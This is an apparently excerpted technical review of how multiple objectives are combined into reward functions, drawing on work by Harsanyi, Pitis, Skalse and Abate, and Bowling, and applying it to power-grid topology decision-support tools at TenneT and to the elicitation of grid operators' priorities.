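The best-known argument for weighted sums comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 studied how to make decisions on behalf of a group. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the theorem with these assumptions:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
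- The group also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

U = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ

Adding people's expected utilities together rules out combining them by max-min or Nash welfare. It does not require a constant exchange rate between euros and lost supply, because each person's utility can be a nonlinear function of the two.

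The theorem does not specify the weights, and they need not be positive. If everyone is indifferent between two plans except a sociopath who prefers the more harmful one, the third assumption lets the group prefer the less harmful one. To guarantee positive weights, one must also assume that the group prefers whatever everyone prefers.

Harsanyi also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. A town may think a line failure likely while the grid company thinks it remote, and the theorem then no longer holds. Pitis suggests applying one set of probabilities, such as the decision-maker's, to everyone's preferences. This is reasonable if the company has better data, but it means the town's belief that a failure is likely counts only as far as the company shares it.

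### Why a Markov reward has to be a weighted sum

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for learning systems. They start with k rewards and a rule that ranks every policy by its expected totals J₁, …, Jₖ, one for each reward. They then ask whether a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can put all the policies in the same order. If any Markov reward can do this, so can a weighted sum of the original rewards:

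R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

So if no weighted sum expresses a goal, no other Markov reward does either, however ingenious its design.

The proof represents each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The total for any Markov reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. This total is therefore a linear function of the list, as are J₁ to Jₖ. Because the ranking depends only on J₁ to Jₖ, two policies that agree on all of them must also get the same total from the single reward. Skalse and Abate show that the lists can vary in every relevant direction, so this holds throughout the space and not just for lists that some policy produces. A linear function that cannot change while J₁ to Jₖ stay the same must be a weighted sum of them, up to a constant.

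For example, a company might be able to supply power to only one of two districts each evening. The first reward is 1 when the north has power, and the second is 1 when the south does. Supplying the north every evening gives averages of 1 and 0, supplying the south gives 0 and 1, and tossing a fair coin each evening gives ½ and ½. The max-min rule ranks the coin toss first. A single reward would instead give x points for an evening of power in the north and y points for one in the south. Tossing the coin then averages (x + y)/2 points, which cannot exceed the larger of x and y, so supplying one of the districts every evening always does at least as well.

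Skalse and Abate work out when a single Markov reward can reproduce four common rules.

| Rule | When a single Markov reward can match it |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | Each lower goal ranks policies exactly as the top goal does, exactly in reverse, or not at all |
| Max-min rule | The same goal has the lowest total under every policy |
| Limit on one goal, then the best result on another | Every policy meets the limit, no policy meets it, or both goals rank policies identically |
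| Number of targets met | The choice of policy never affects whether a target is met |

These are degenerate cases, in which the rule no longer has to settle any conflict between goals.

The theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies. If only one particular policy needs to come out best, some Markov reward always achieves this, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But the designer then has to know the right policy beforehand. Skalse and Abate add that training in a complex environment often stops short of the best policy, so the order of the others matters too. The order matters even more in decision support, because the operator may see several options and choose the second or third.

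They also consider requirements about what could happen, such as always being able to return to the starting state. N-1 security is one of these, since it concerns the flows that would follow a failure, and most of these failures never occur. An ordinary reward can express it for one known network by listing the acceptable states, but no single reward can do so for every network, and the network changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance. Grid companies avoid the problem by running new failure simulations and treating the result as a constraint.

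### Tonight's bills and the life of a transformer

Silver and colleagues also listed trade-offs over time among the things a scalar reward can represent. Pitis shows that these trade-offs cause problems when goals have different discount factors.

Suppose the discount factor per evening is 0.90 for lower bills and 0.99 for longer equipment life. Seen from tonight, the weight of equipment life relative to bills grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 with each evening ahead. Ten evenings ahead, it is about 2.6 times its value tonight.

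In an example with invented figures, each evening the company can either run a transformer hard, which saves €1,000 on bills, or spare it, which extends its life by an amount worth €500. Running it hard is better as long as the relative weight of equipment life is below 2. That weight starts at 1 and grows by 10% each evening, so it first exceeds 2 on the ninth evening, when it is 1.1⁸, or 2.14. The best plan is therefore to run the transformer hard for eight evenings and spare it from then on.

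| Plan | Value seen from tonight |
|---|---|
| Run hard every evening | €10,000 |
| Spare every evening | €50,000 |
| Run hard for eight evenings, then spare | €51,800 |

But if the software repeats the calculation on the ninth evening, that evening is now "tonight", so the relative weight is back at 1 and the best plan is again to run the transformer hard for eight evenings. The company never spares the transformer and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis illustrates this with a procrastinator who values work and play. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, working from the start 3.00, and playing forever 1.00. The procrastinator chooses the first plan every day and so plays forever.

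Pitis proves that no better way of merging the goals would help. The proof adds one assumption to Harsanyi's, dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's preferences. Suppose a merged score exists and has a single discount factor. If two policies do equally well on bills but differ on equipment life, only equipment life can decide between them, so the merged score has to discount at 0.99. If they do equally well on equipment life but differ on bills, the same reasoning gives 0.90, and the score cannot have both discount factors.

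Letting the reward depend on the past solves this problem. After each evening, the company multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor and uses the result as the next evening's weight. After eight evenings, equipment life counts 2.14 times as much relative to bills as it did at first, and the software spares the transformer as planned. This requires only one extra number per goal, and if the designer adds these numbers to the state, a scalar Markov reward works again.

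But the relative weight keeps growing. After 50 evenings it is about 117 times its original value, so a preference the company had seven weeks earlier makes it almost ignore bills. Pitis recognises that this lets the first decision-maker dictate to all later ones. Proposed compromises include resetting the weights after a fixed number of steps and letting old preferences fade gradually.

This problem does not arise if both goals have the same discount factor. A company that measures equipment life by replacement cost, and discounts all money at the same rate, can add the two goals together. The problem is more likely when the goals belong to different people, such as tenants who will move away in two years and engineers who will maintain the transformer for thirty.

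### When one score is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a scalar reward requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the system observes and does. They state five axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
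- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

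Preferences can be expressed as a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The number of goals makes no difference. For example, a self-driving taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, but one number per step is enough if the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms. The numbers have no meaning on their own, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the preferences unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) raises the same difficulty by asking what a reward of "7" means.

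The first four axioms already guarantee a scalar reward of some kind. At each step, the designer can set the reward equal to the change in the utility of the history so far. This reward accounts for risk aversion, though computing it may require a complete record of the past. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can give totals that reflect this kind of caution for every possible history. Silver and colleagues do not limit themselves to Markov rewards, so their claim about risk can still be true.

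### Which axiom would an operator reject?

An operator who puts safety above every other goal rejects continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) formalize this as an axiom called Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. They show that such preferences need a reward with two numbers, which the system compares lexicographically, using the second number only when the first numbers are equal.

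Grid operators probably do not have such preferences. Every plan leaves some chance of a blackout, so an operator who followed the rule strictly would pay any sum for the smallest reduction in that chance. N-1 security does not require this, because it covers the loss of one component and leaves the smaller risk that two unrelated ones fail together. PJM also sets a price on exceeding a line limit.

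Independence is harder to accept. The company with two districts may be indifferent between supplying the north and supplying the south, but prefer to toss a coin because that gives both districts a chance. This preference violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either. A defender of the axiom can reply that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance, and that the history should include this difference.

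Limits on averages also conflict with independence, as Bowling and colleagues show. If the company in the four-plan example limits the expected cut to 45%, it prefers plan B (€160,000 and a 40% cut) to plan A (€100,000 and 60%), because A exceeds the limit. But if the choice is between a 50/50 chance of A or plan C (€200,000 and 10%) and a 50/50 chance of B or C, both options meet the limit, and the company prefers the one with A because it costs €30,000 less on average. If a 60% cut is unacceptable on any evening, the company should apply the limit to every outcome instead of the average. This removes the reversal, but a limit with no exceptions violates continuity.

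Operators may violate completeness more often than any other axiom. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference at all. An operator who has no view on how many euros a safer evening for a town is worth still has none after a programmer sets the weight. Groups may also violate transitivity because their pooled preferences can form a cycle, which no scalar reward can fit, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows.

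The fifth axiom fails when the value of an action depends on what the system did earlier. Suppose a crew has to service a line on either the day shift or the night shift, but not both. A Markov reward that makes both day-only and night-only service optimal also makes it optimal to service the line twice or not at all. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) handles a case with this structure by setting a minimum and a maximum on how often the system takes the action. Recording in the state whether the crew has already serviced the line would also solve the problem. The same remedy works when the system should spare a district that lost supply yesterday.

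### Is an approximate score good enough?

A score that doesn't express a goal exactly may still lead to nearly the same decisions. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the loss can be, and in some cases there is none. If costs are in whole euros and cuts in whole percentage points, a penalty of 101 points per euro and one point per percentage point ranks plans with certain results exactly as a lexicographic order would, comparing costs first and using cuts only to break ties. This works because no cut can exceed 100%. The match can fail when results are uncertain, since expected costs may differ by as little as a tenth of a cent, which a difference in cuts can outweigh.

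The most even-handed reward gives equal points to the two districts, so a system that supplies the north every evening earns as much as one that shares power between them. The south may therefore get no power at all even when the system earns the highest possible score.

A single score meant to rank some goals above others can also fail because of how its points add up. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to produce scientific ideas, uses a checklist with five primary criteria and several secondary ones. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria scores one point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other idea scores one point for every criterion it meets, primary or secondary. The formula is supposed to put the primary criteria first, but an idea that meets all five primary criteria scores 5, while one that meets three primary and three secondary criteria scores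 6.

Designers still use weighted sums, though some are careful about how they set the weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits weights to people's preferences and keeps every combination of weights that agrees with them. A grid assistant could use such a range to check whether its recommendation depends on the exact weights. In the four-plan example, plan A wins at any rate below €2,000 per percentage point. If the company's preferences fit any rate from €500 to €1,500, the assistant can recommend A without knowing the exact rate. If they fit any rate from €1,500 to €2,500, the assistant should show the operator both A and C.

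More expressive methods are available, but *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying a goal and found none that was both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Skalse and Abate suggest that a system could learn directly from any smooth function of the totals, including a softened version of max-min. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) provides guarantees for a class of such functions that includes the weighted sum.

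For many control rooms, a weighted sum is probably enough if it covers only goals that the operator is willing to trade off against each other. N-1 security and a ceiling on each district's cut can stay outside the score as constraints, and past cuts can go into the state. The constraints also let the weighted sum select plans that no weights could select without them. In the four-plan example, limiting the cut to 45% every evening leaves only B and C. Any rate below about €1,333 per percentage point then selects B, which no rate could do while A was available.

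## How does a tool in a working grid control room treat its goals?

GridOptions, the tool in use at the Dutch grid company TenneT, combines most of the rules described so far. In a single calculation, it applies constraints, then a ranking of goals, then a weighted sum, and gives the operator several plans to choose from. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version and the shortage of grid capacity that prompted it. In a growing number of Dutch regions, customers could not get new or larger connections, maintenance regularly had to wait, and redispatch costs had risen. The tool covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where cheap land has attracted solar parks, and can propose changes at nine substations.

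### Five objectives and a few limits

A substation of this kind has two busbars, heavy conductors to which lines, power stations and local networks connect, joined by a switch called a busbar coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, so power that passed between the bars has to take another route through the grid. When it is safe, operators prefer the standard layout, in which every coupler is closed. In the evening, operators consider GridOptions plans, each of which sets a topology for every hour of the next day.

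The calculation minimises five quantities:

- the loading of lines while every component works, known as N-0;
- the loading of lines after any single failure (N-1);
- the number of times in the day when the topology changes;
- the number of open couplers;
- the amount of switching needed to get from one topology to the next.

The last three stand for simplicity. A plan that opens one coupler at six in the morning and leaves it open until midnight does well on all three.

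The tool also limits each topology to three open couplers and requires each busbar at a split substation to keep at least two connections to the rest of the grid. A further filter removes any topology in which a single failure would cut off part of the network. This filter would probably reject a plan that relieves a line by leaving a town on a single supply line, as long as the network model includes that line. It gives residents some protection, although it checks whether parts of the network could be cut off without considering how many people live there.

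N-1 loading is one of the objectives, even though EU rules treat N-1 security as a limit. The algorithm first applies it as a limit, then tries to reduce it further. Operators also treat the limit flexibly. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on two half-shifts of observation at TenneT, reports that they sometimes let N-1 loading reach 100 to 120% for a while, knowingly accepting the risk that the wrong component fails during that time.

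### From every topology to about 30 plans

The program first calculates the line loadings for every permitted topology in every hour, both with all components working and after each possible failure. To do this fast enough, it uses the DC approximation, a simplified model that ignores losses and differences in voltage. The model is linear, so when a line fails or a substation splits, the program can update an earlier result instead of starting again.

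This produces far too many results to build plans from, so a lexicographic filter reduces their number. For each hour, it keeps only the topologies that stay within the security limits, then counts how many consecutive hours each one remains safe. It first selects the topology with the longest safe run. It then finds the hour with the fewest selected topologies and adds the longest-lasting topology available there, repeating this step until every hour has a minimum number of candidates. Viebahn and colleagues call this "Tetris selection".

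Safety therefore ranks first and duration second. Because safety acts as a limit, the filter does not give up a stable topology to gain unneeded margin. Durations are in whole hours, so ties are common, and lower-ranked goals, such as the number of open couplers, break them.

Next, the program turns the surviving topologies into plans for the whole day. It draws many random sets of weights for the five objectives. For each set, it builds a network in which every point is a topology at a certain hour, and every link to the next hour has a score, which is a weighted sum of the loading and the switching effort. A plan is a path through this network from the first hour to the last. The program finds the path with the lowest total score using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route.

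A two-hour example with invented figures shows how the weights matter. Topology X loads the worst line to 80% at five o'clock and 95% at six, while topology Y loads it to 90% and then 75%. Each percentage point adds 1 to a plan's penalty, and each change of topology adds w. The total penalty is 175 for keeping X, 165 for keeping Y, and 155 + w for changing from X to Y. Changing is therefore best if w is below 10, and keeping Y is best if it is above 10. The program draws many values of w, so it finds both plans, and the operator chooses between them.

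Adding up hourly loadings can hide a bad hour, but the filter limits the harm by removing topologies that overload a line. Viebahn and colleagues say that random sampling of weights is optimal only with a very large number of samples, but even with unlimited samples, the weighted sum would never rank plans in a concave part of the Pareto front first. The program keeps several of the best paths for each set of weights, which may recover some of these plans. It also adds every plan that keeps a single safe topology all day.

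To keep the final selection varied, the program groups the plans by the substations they switch, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average, and a few with the fewest changes, leaving about 20 to 30 plans. An operator who would rather avoid switching a certain substation can look in another group. The commercial simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations then recalculates the remaining plans with a full AC model, and a table shows the operator the highest loading, the switching and the open couplers for each hour.

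Relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, according to Viebahn and colleagues. In one case, switching two substations in the morning relieved congestion in several hours. A cut of that size would bring a line at 105% back within its limit, but not one at 140%. The paper does not give the number of days behind the figure, so the figure is better evidence of what the tool can do on a suitable day than of what it saves in a year.

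### Why operators see a fixed shortlist

TenneT at first limited the program to a fixed shortlist of plans, which it drew up by running the search offline on a large set of past days. Each evening the tool only simulates the listed plans against the new forecast. The full calculation took too long to run every day, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, so twenty new plans every evening would have overwhelmed them. The developers revise the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

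Familiarity is therefore a goal in its own right, although it isn't one of the five objectives, and it takes priority over finding the best plan for a particular day. This seems sensible if operators are to judge the advice themselves, but the list contains plans that did well on earlier days, so it may not include the best plan for tonight.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool had eight users in 2025, all senior operators, and that the three who filled in a usability questionnaire rated it easy to use. Operators start from the standard layout and open the alternatives if that layout shows congestion. In October 2025, Koster described the tool as at an early stage of development and found that operators compared its options with their own judgement.

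LF Energy's April 2026 case study, *Grid Security at Scale*, lists topology optimisation with machine learning among TenneT's measures against congestion but does not mention GridOptions. It also reports that TenneT's new platform for security calculations is at least ten times faster than the old one, and that TenneT is developing a single interface for operators. Faster simulation could remove one reason for the fixed shortlist, but another would remain, because operators need time to understand a new plan.

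### What a menu can leave out

If a menu comes from a search that examines only some of the possible plans, an operator cannot tell whether a better plan exists. Measuring how much such a search misses requires the complete Pareto front. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) calculates this front for one highly congested day on part of the Dutch grid, using four objectives: the worst N-1 loading of the day, the largest number of open couplers, the number of topology changes, and the number of hours outside the standard layout.

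Between 19,590 and 39,180 topologies were available in each hour, which allows roughly 10¹⁰⁶ different plans for the day, too many to check one by one. The block algorithm solves this by using operators' preference for only a few changes a day. A plan with at most five changes divides the day into at most six blocks of hours, each with one topology, and there are only 44,552 ways to divide 24 hours this way.

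The best topology for a block is the one with the lowest loading in its worst hour. The choice in one block does not affect the loading in another, so the algorithm can choose each block's topology separately and take the highest resulting loading as that of the whole plan. It repeats this for every limit on open couplers from zero to three, and for every way of assigning the standard layout to some of the blocks. The paper's formula gives a total of about 3.35 million evaluations. The run took under three minutes, not counting the substantial work of calculating line loadings beforehand.

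The complete front has 83 distinct trade-offs, and 163,807,652 different plans achieve them. One trade-off keeps the worst loading at about 80%, with three open couplers and five changes. Other plans stay below 100% with only two open couplers, or with a single change of topology. Plans without overloads never use the standard layout during the day, because its N-1 loading was 100% or more in every hour and reached 144% in one. Only 14 of the 83 trade-offs avoid overloads. The other 69 fail the N-1 rule because loading was an objective without a limit, and an operator would have to filter them out first.

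Groeneveld and colleagues then tested an evolutionary search on the same day. It starts with many plans, combines parts of them, changes some hours at random, keeps the better results and repeats. They ran each of 12 settings 15 times, for about 30 minutes per run. The best setting found 9 of the 83 trade-offs. It also found 21 of the next-best ones, which only plans on the front can beat, so many of its plans were good. But no setting found a plan free of overloads.

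An operator with only that menu would have concluded that switching could not solve the problem, and might have paid power stations to change their output. In the model, one change of topology during the day solved the problem. The operator would have seen plenty of sensible options and no sign that the most useful ones were missing.

Other searches may do better. Random changes tend to add switches to a plan, and Groeneveld and colleagues suggest testing a lower rate of change. They did not compare their algorithm directly with GridOptions. GridOptions might have done well on this day because its filter begins with the topologies that are safe in each hour. If it used a fixed shortlist, its success would depend on whether the list already included a suitable plan.

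Even the exact front is complete only for its four objectives. TenneT also wants to minimise switching between successive topologies, which is the fifth objective of GridOptions. The block algorithm cannot include this objective because switching depends on pairs of topologies, and the algorithm handles each block separately. A plan with slightly higher loading but far fewer switching operations may therefore be missing from the front, although an operator might prefer it.

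The study also covers a single day, chosen for heavy congestion. It uses the DC approximation throughout, so a plan below 100% in the model may still have voltage or stability problems. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found in a benchmark that no topology tool yet handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together automatically, accurately and at scale. NESO considers the method GridOptions uses, a DC calculation followed by an AC check, mature for thermal limits.

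The study also treats the forecast as exact, but real forecasts can be badly wrong, so a complete menu calculated from one may not fit the actual conditions on the grid. Koster watched an operator deal with a line that rose to 120% when the forecast had shown no congestion. A producer had declared an output of 0 megawatts but was delivering 70. The operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, found neither sufficient, and isolated a section of the grid, giving up N-1 security there until redispatch took effect.

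### Learning first, planning afterwards

Another way to get new plans quickly is to do most of the computation in advance by training a system on past days. The Austrian company enliteAI and TenneT tried this in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025). They trained two agents on 50 days of historical data. One agent proposes a topology for a single hour. Its scalar reward gives a weight of 0.15 to low loading in that hour, 0.7 to the number of following hours in which the topology stays safe, and 0.15 to low loading during those hours. The other agent learns from whole days, with a weight of 0.95 on loading and 0.05 on leaving the topology unchanged.

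After training, the agent proposes one topology for each hour of the new day. A planning program then works out when to switch between these topologies. For each possible number of changes, it selects the plan with the lowest peak loading, then discards that plan if one with fewer changes has equal or lower peak loading. The remaining plans form a menu of trade-offs between N-1 loading and the number of changes, which takes 4 to 7 minutes to produce.

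El Manyari and colleagues count a day as solved if at least one plan keeps N-1 loading below 100%. Their methods solved all 31 test days from the same period as the training data. On 181 later days, they solved more than 75%, which was better than a set of fixed plans that operators use. The drop matters because a control room always works on days after the training period, and the grid and its customers keep changing.

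Up to 45 of the later days remained unsolved, and it is hard to tell whether no safe plan existed or the agent did not propose the right topologies. The planner can only arrange the topologies the agent proposes, so the reward weights partly determine the options before any operator sees them. Running the block algorithm on the same days could distinguish between these explanations, at least within the DC model.

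### Where cost and people come in

The three methods have different lists of objectives, but all of the objectives are technological.

| Does the method minimise it? | GridOptions | Block algorithm | Learning and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line loading with everything working | yes | no | no |
| Line loading after a single failure | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of topology changes | yes | yes | yes |
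| Number of open couplers | yes | yes | no, but at most three |
| Switching between successive topologies | yes | no | no |
| Hours outside the standard layout | no | yes | no |
| Cost in euros | no | no | no |
| Effects on customers | no | no | no |

Cost depends on the choice of remedy. Viebahn and colleagues describe switching as "non-costly", and any plan that removes an overload by switching may avoid a redispatch payment. El Manyari and colleagues suggest that their method could save millions of euros a year, but they did not measure costs. Operators have to use other systems to work out whether a complicated switching plan is worth more than a modest redispatch.

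This arrangement works only while switching is the sole remedy. Viebahn and colleagues list redispatch as a possible extension, but the new objectives they suggest concern voltage and stability. If redispatch were added without a cost objective, the calculation would treat it as free and use it wherever it reduced loading.

Operators have their own reasons for rejecting a plan. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators at European grid companies several topologies and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The operators' answers led to constraints on voltage, new congestion elsewhere and coordination with neighbouring grids, among other things. These would make the plans more practical, but they too concern running the network.

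GridOptions was built partly to serve social goals, since better use of the grid can make supply more secure and let new customers connect. Its calculation measures neither security of supply nor new connections, and it does not record who would lose supply if a plan went wrong. Groeneveld and colleagues regret the lack of a measure for the risk that demand cannot be met, though that too would be a single figure for the whole grid. A later section discusses what can happen when a goal is missing.

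Adding such a goal might require very little compromise on the existing ones. On the day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, an average of about two million plans achieved each trade-off among the four objectives. Plans with the same trade-off are equally good on those objectives but can use different topologies, so they may expose different customers to an outage. GridOptions already has to simulate busbar failures that disconnect local demand or generation. TenneT could use those results to choose, among equally good plans, the one that puts the fewest homes or hospitals at risk.

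## How are operators' priorities obtained, and does their choice settle the trade-off?

GridOptions draws the weights for its objectives at random, without input from operators, whose priorities enter only at the end, when they choose a plan. A designer can also ask operators for their priorities before the search begins, or have the software learn them during the search. Operators who are asked beforehand have to judge how much of one goal they would give up for another, while those who choose afterwards judge a finished plan for that night.

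### Asking before the search

The quickest method is to ask operators to state their weights, but people tend to report how important each goal feels rather than how much of one goal they would give up for a given gain in another.

Swing weighting avoids this problem by asking about specific ranges. In the evening shortage from earlier, the permitted plans run from plan A, which costs €100,000 with a 60% cut in the worst-hit district, to plan C, which costs €200,000 with a 10% cut. Plan B is in between. An analyst describes an imaginary plan with the worst cost and the worst cut, €200,000 and 60%, and asks which the operator would rather improve to its best value. Suppose the operator chooses the cut. The analyst gives the reduction from 60% to 10% a score of 100, then asks how much lowering the cost from €200,000 to €100,000 is worth by comparison. The operator says 50.

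Fifty percentage points of supply therefore count twice as much as €100,000, so each percentage point is worth €4,000. The weights are two thirds for the cut and one third for cost. If each objective runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), plan C scores 0.67, plan B 0.40 and plan A 0.33.

These weights are valid only for those ranges. On a milder evening, the available plans might span the same range of costs but cut supply by only 10 to 20%. The swing in supply is then worth €40,000 to this operator, so cost should get the score of 100 and the cut only 40. Software that kept the old weights would treat each percentage point as worth €20,000 instead of €4,000.

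An analyst can also ask the operator to choose between pairs of plans instead of asking for numbers. Plan C costs €100,000 more than plan A and cuts supply by 50 percentage points less, so an operator who prefers C values each point at more than €2,000. The analyst might then ask the operator to choose between C and an imaginary plan that costs €150,000 and cuts supply by 20%. An operator who prefers the imaginary plan values each point at less than €5,000. Further questions can narrow the range, provided the operator has a constant rate in mind. If the answers fit no single rate, perhaps because the district's clinic has to close once the cut passes 45%, a weighted sum is the wrong rule for that operator.

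None of these questions can reveal a goal that nobody listed. Value-focused thinking, a method from decision analysis, therefore starts with what people care about and considers the options later. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-enhanced critical infrastructure systems*, Pudney, Mills and colleagues (2025) adapt it into a conceptual framework for judging AI in critical infrastructure. Their surveys indicated that general AI principles, such as the OECD's, are not enough on their own to guide AI's use there.

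### Learning from comparisons

Software can also use comparisons as training data. A teacher looks at two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and the program fits a reward to the answers. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend this method to several objectives. Their learned reward has one number per objective, and every comparison comes with a set of weights. The program assumes that the teacher prefers stretch 1 to stretch 0 with probability

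P = e^S₁ / (e^S₀ + e^S₁)

where S₀ and S₁ are the weighted, discounted totals of the learned reward. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the teacher's answers.

One of their tests simulates an energy store. At each step, the agent observes the stored energy, renewable output, demand and market price, then decides how much to charge or discharge. Its two goals are to spend less on electricity and to discharge less often, which is a proxy for longer equipment life. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, and each comparison covers 10 steps. In every round of feedback, the teacher judges 300 pairs under 10 sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers.

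Over five runs, the agent that learned from comparisons achieved a higher average utility across the possible weights than an agent that learned directly from the true rewards. The two agents matched on hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of outcomes a front dominates.

The teacher, however, was a script that added up the true rewards, applied the weights and picked the stretch with the higher total. It therefore had no information about the goals beyond what the rival agent had, so the better result must come from the learning process. It is not evidence that people's preferences contain something that a written reward misses. A person who took ten seconds per answer would need more than eight hours for a single round.

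The comparisons also leave the trade-off open. The teacher answers questions such as "which is better if cost counts for 70% and equipment life for 30%?" The system can learn from the answers how to assess cost and equipment life, which is useful when a goal is hard to write down, but somebody still has to supply the 70% and 30% weights. Mu and colleagues present this as an advantage because an operator can change the weights at any time without retraining the system.

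Mu and colleagues also prove that a teacher who compares policies on one objective at a time can, in principle, identify the whole Pareto front, including any dents. These comparisons need no exchange rate between objectives, but they do not determine which policy on the front to use. The proofs assume that the teacher can compare any two stretches and has preferences that are transitive and stable over time. Mu and colleagues accept that real preferences may not meet these conditions.

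### Feedback on a first batch of plans

Operators may find it easier to react to plans than to answer abstract questions. In *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) use such reactions to steer a search for switching plans. They observe that no model contains everything an operator knows, so a plan that costs slightly more than the cheapest may be better in ways the model leaves out.

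The program first finds the lowest possible cost of generation. It then looks for plans that cost at most 5% more, putting random weights on the switches so that different runs favour different switches. Once it has 100 plans, someone ranks them, and the program compares the top ten with the whole batch. If a line is in service in 90% of all the plans but in only 40% of the top ten, the person seems to favour plans with that line out of service, so the program adds a weight of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 against keeping it in. It does the same for every switch and generates another 100 plans.

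Bannmüller and colleagues tried this on two standard test grids, with 57 and 118 buses, or connection points. They reduced the line capacities to create congestion and looked at a single moment with fixed demand. Six formulas represented things an operator might want, such as less overloading or a layout close to the standard one, but no operators took part.

On the larger grid, with line switching only, feedback led to better plans for three of the six: particular switching actions, total overload and overall line loading. It did not help find particular combinations of switches, a workable switching order or a layout close to the standard one. On the smaller grid, feedback did better on combinations and switching order, but still not on closeness to the standard layout.

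That remaining failure is a problem in a control room because operators at TenneT prefer to stay close to the standard layout. The first search looks for variety in the switches, which pulls it away from that layout. Operators cannot use feedback to favour plans that are missing from the first batch, so they could rank all 100 plans carefully and still get nothing closer to what they wanted.

Ranking 100 plans is also a lot of work for a person. When the batch was reduced to ten plans and the ranking to a top three, the typical result was slightly worse and the best plans from the larger batch no longer appeared, though some useful ones remained.

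### Evidence instead of a recommendation

When the choice comes last, the way the software presents the plans matters a great deal. If it recommends a single plan, operators may accept the advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Miller proposed a remedy called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software may filter out unlikely options but need not recommend any of the others. The user decides which option to examine, and the software gives the evidence for and against it. For plan C in the evening shortage, it might show that the district keeps 90% of its supply, that the plan costs twice as much as A, and that it loads the busiest line to 97%.

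Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, describe GridOptions in similar terms and credit it with reducing both errors. Their paper, part of the AI4REALNET project, is a design study based on two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked. They did not measure how often operators wrongly rely on the tool.

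Controlled experiments on other tasks have produced conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features. Evaluative AI improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with the usual recommendation and explanation, but it slightly increased under-reliance.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Online participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They received £3, plus up to £6 for accuracy. One group had no help, a second saw a recommendation, a third saw the evidence, and a fourth saw both. The evaluative AI group had one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against. This group did not make significantly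 better estimates, and its members engaged little with the evidence.

The buttons may be part of the reason. As Kornowicz points out, the house-price participants saw some evidence by default, whereas the income participants had to ask for it. The tasks and payments also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, a control room would do well to display the main evidence against a plan by default.

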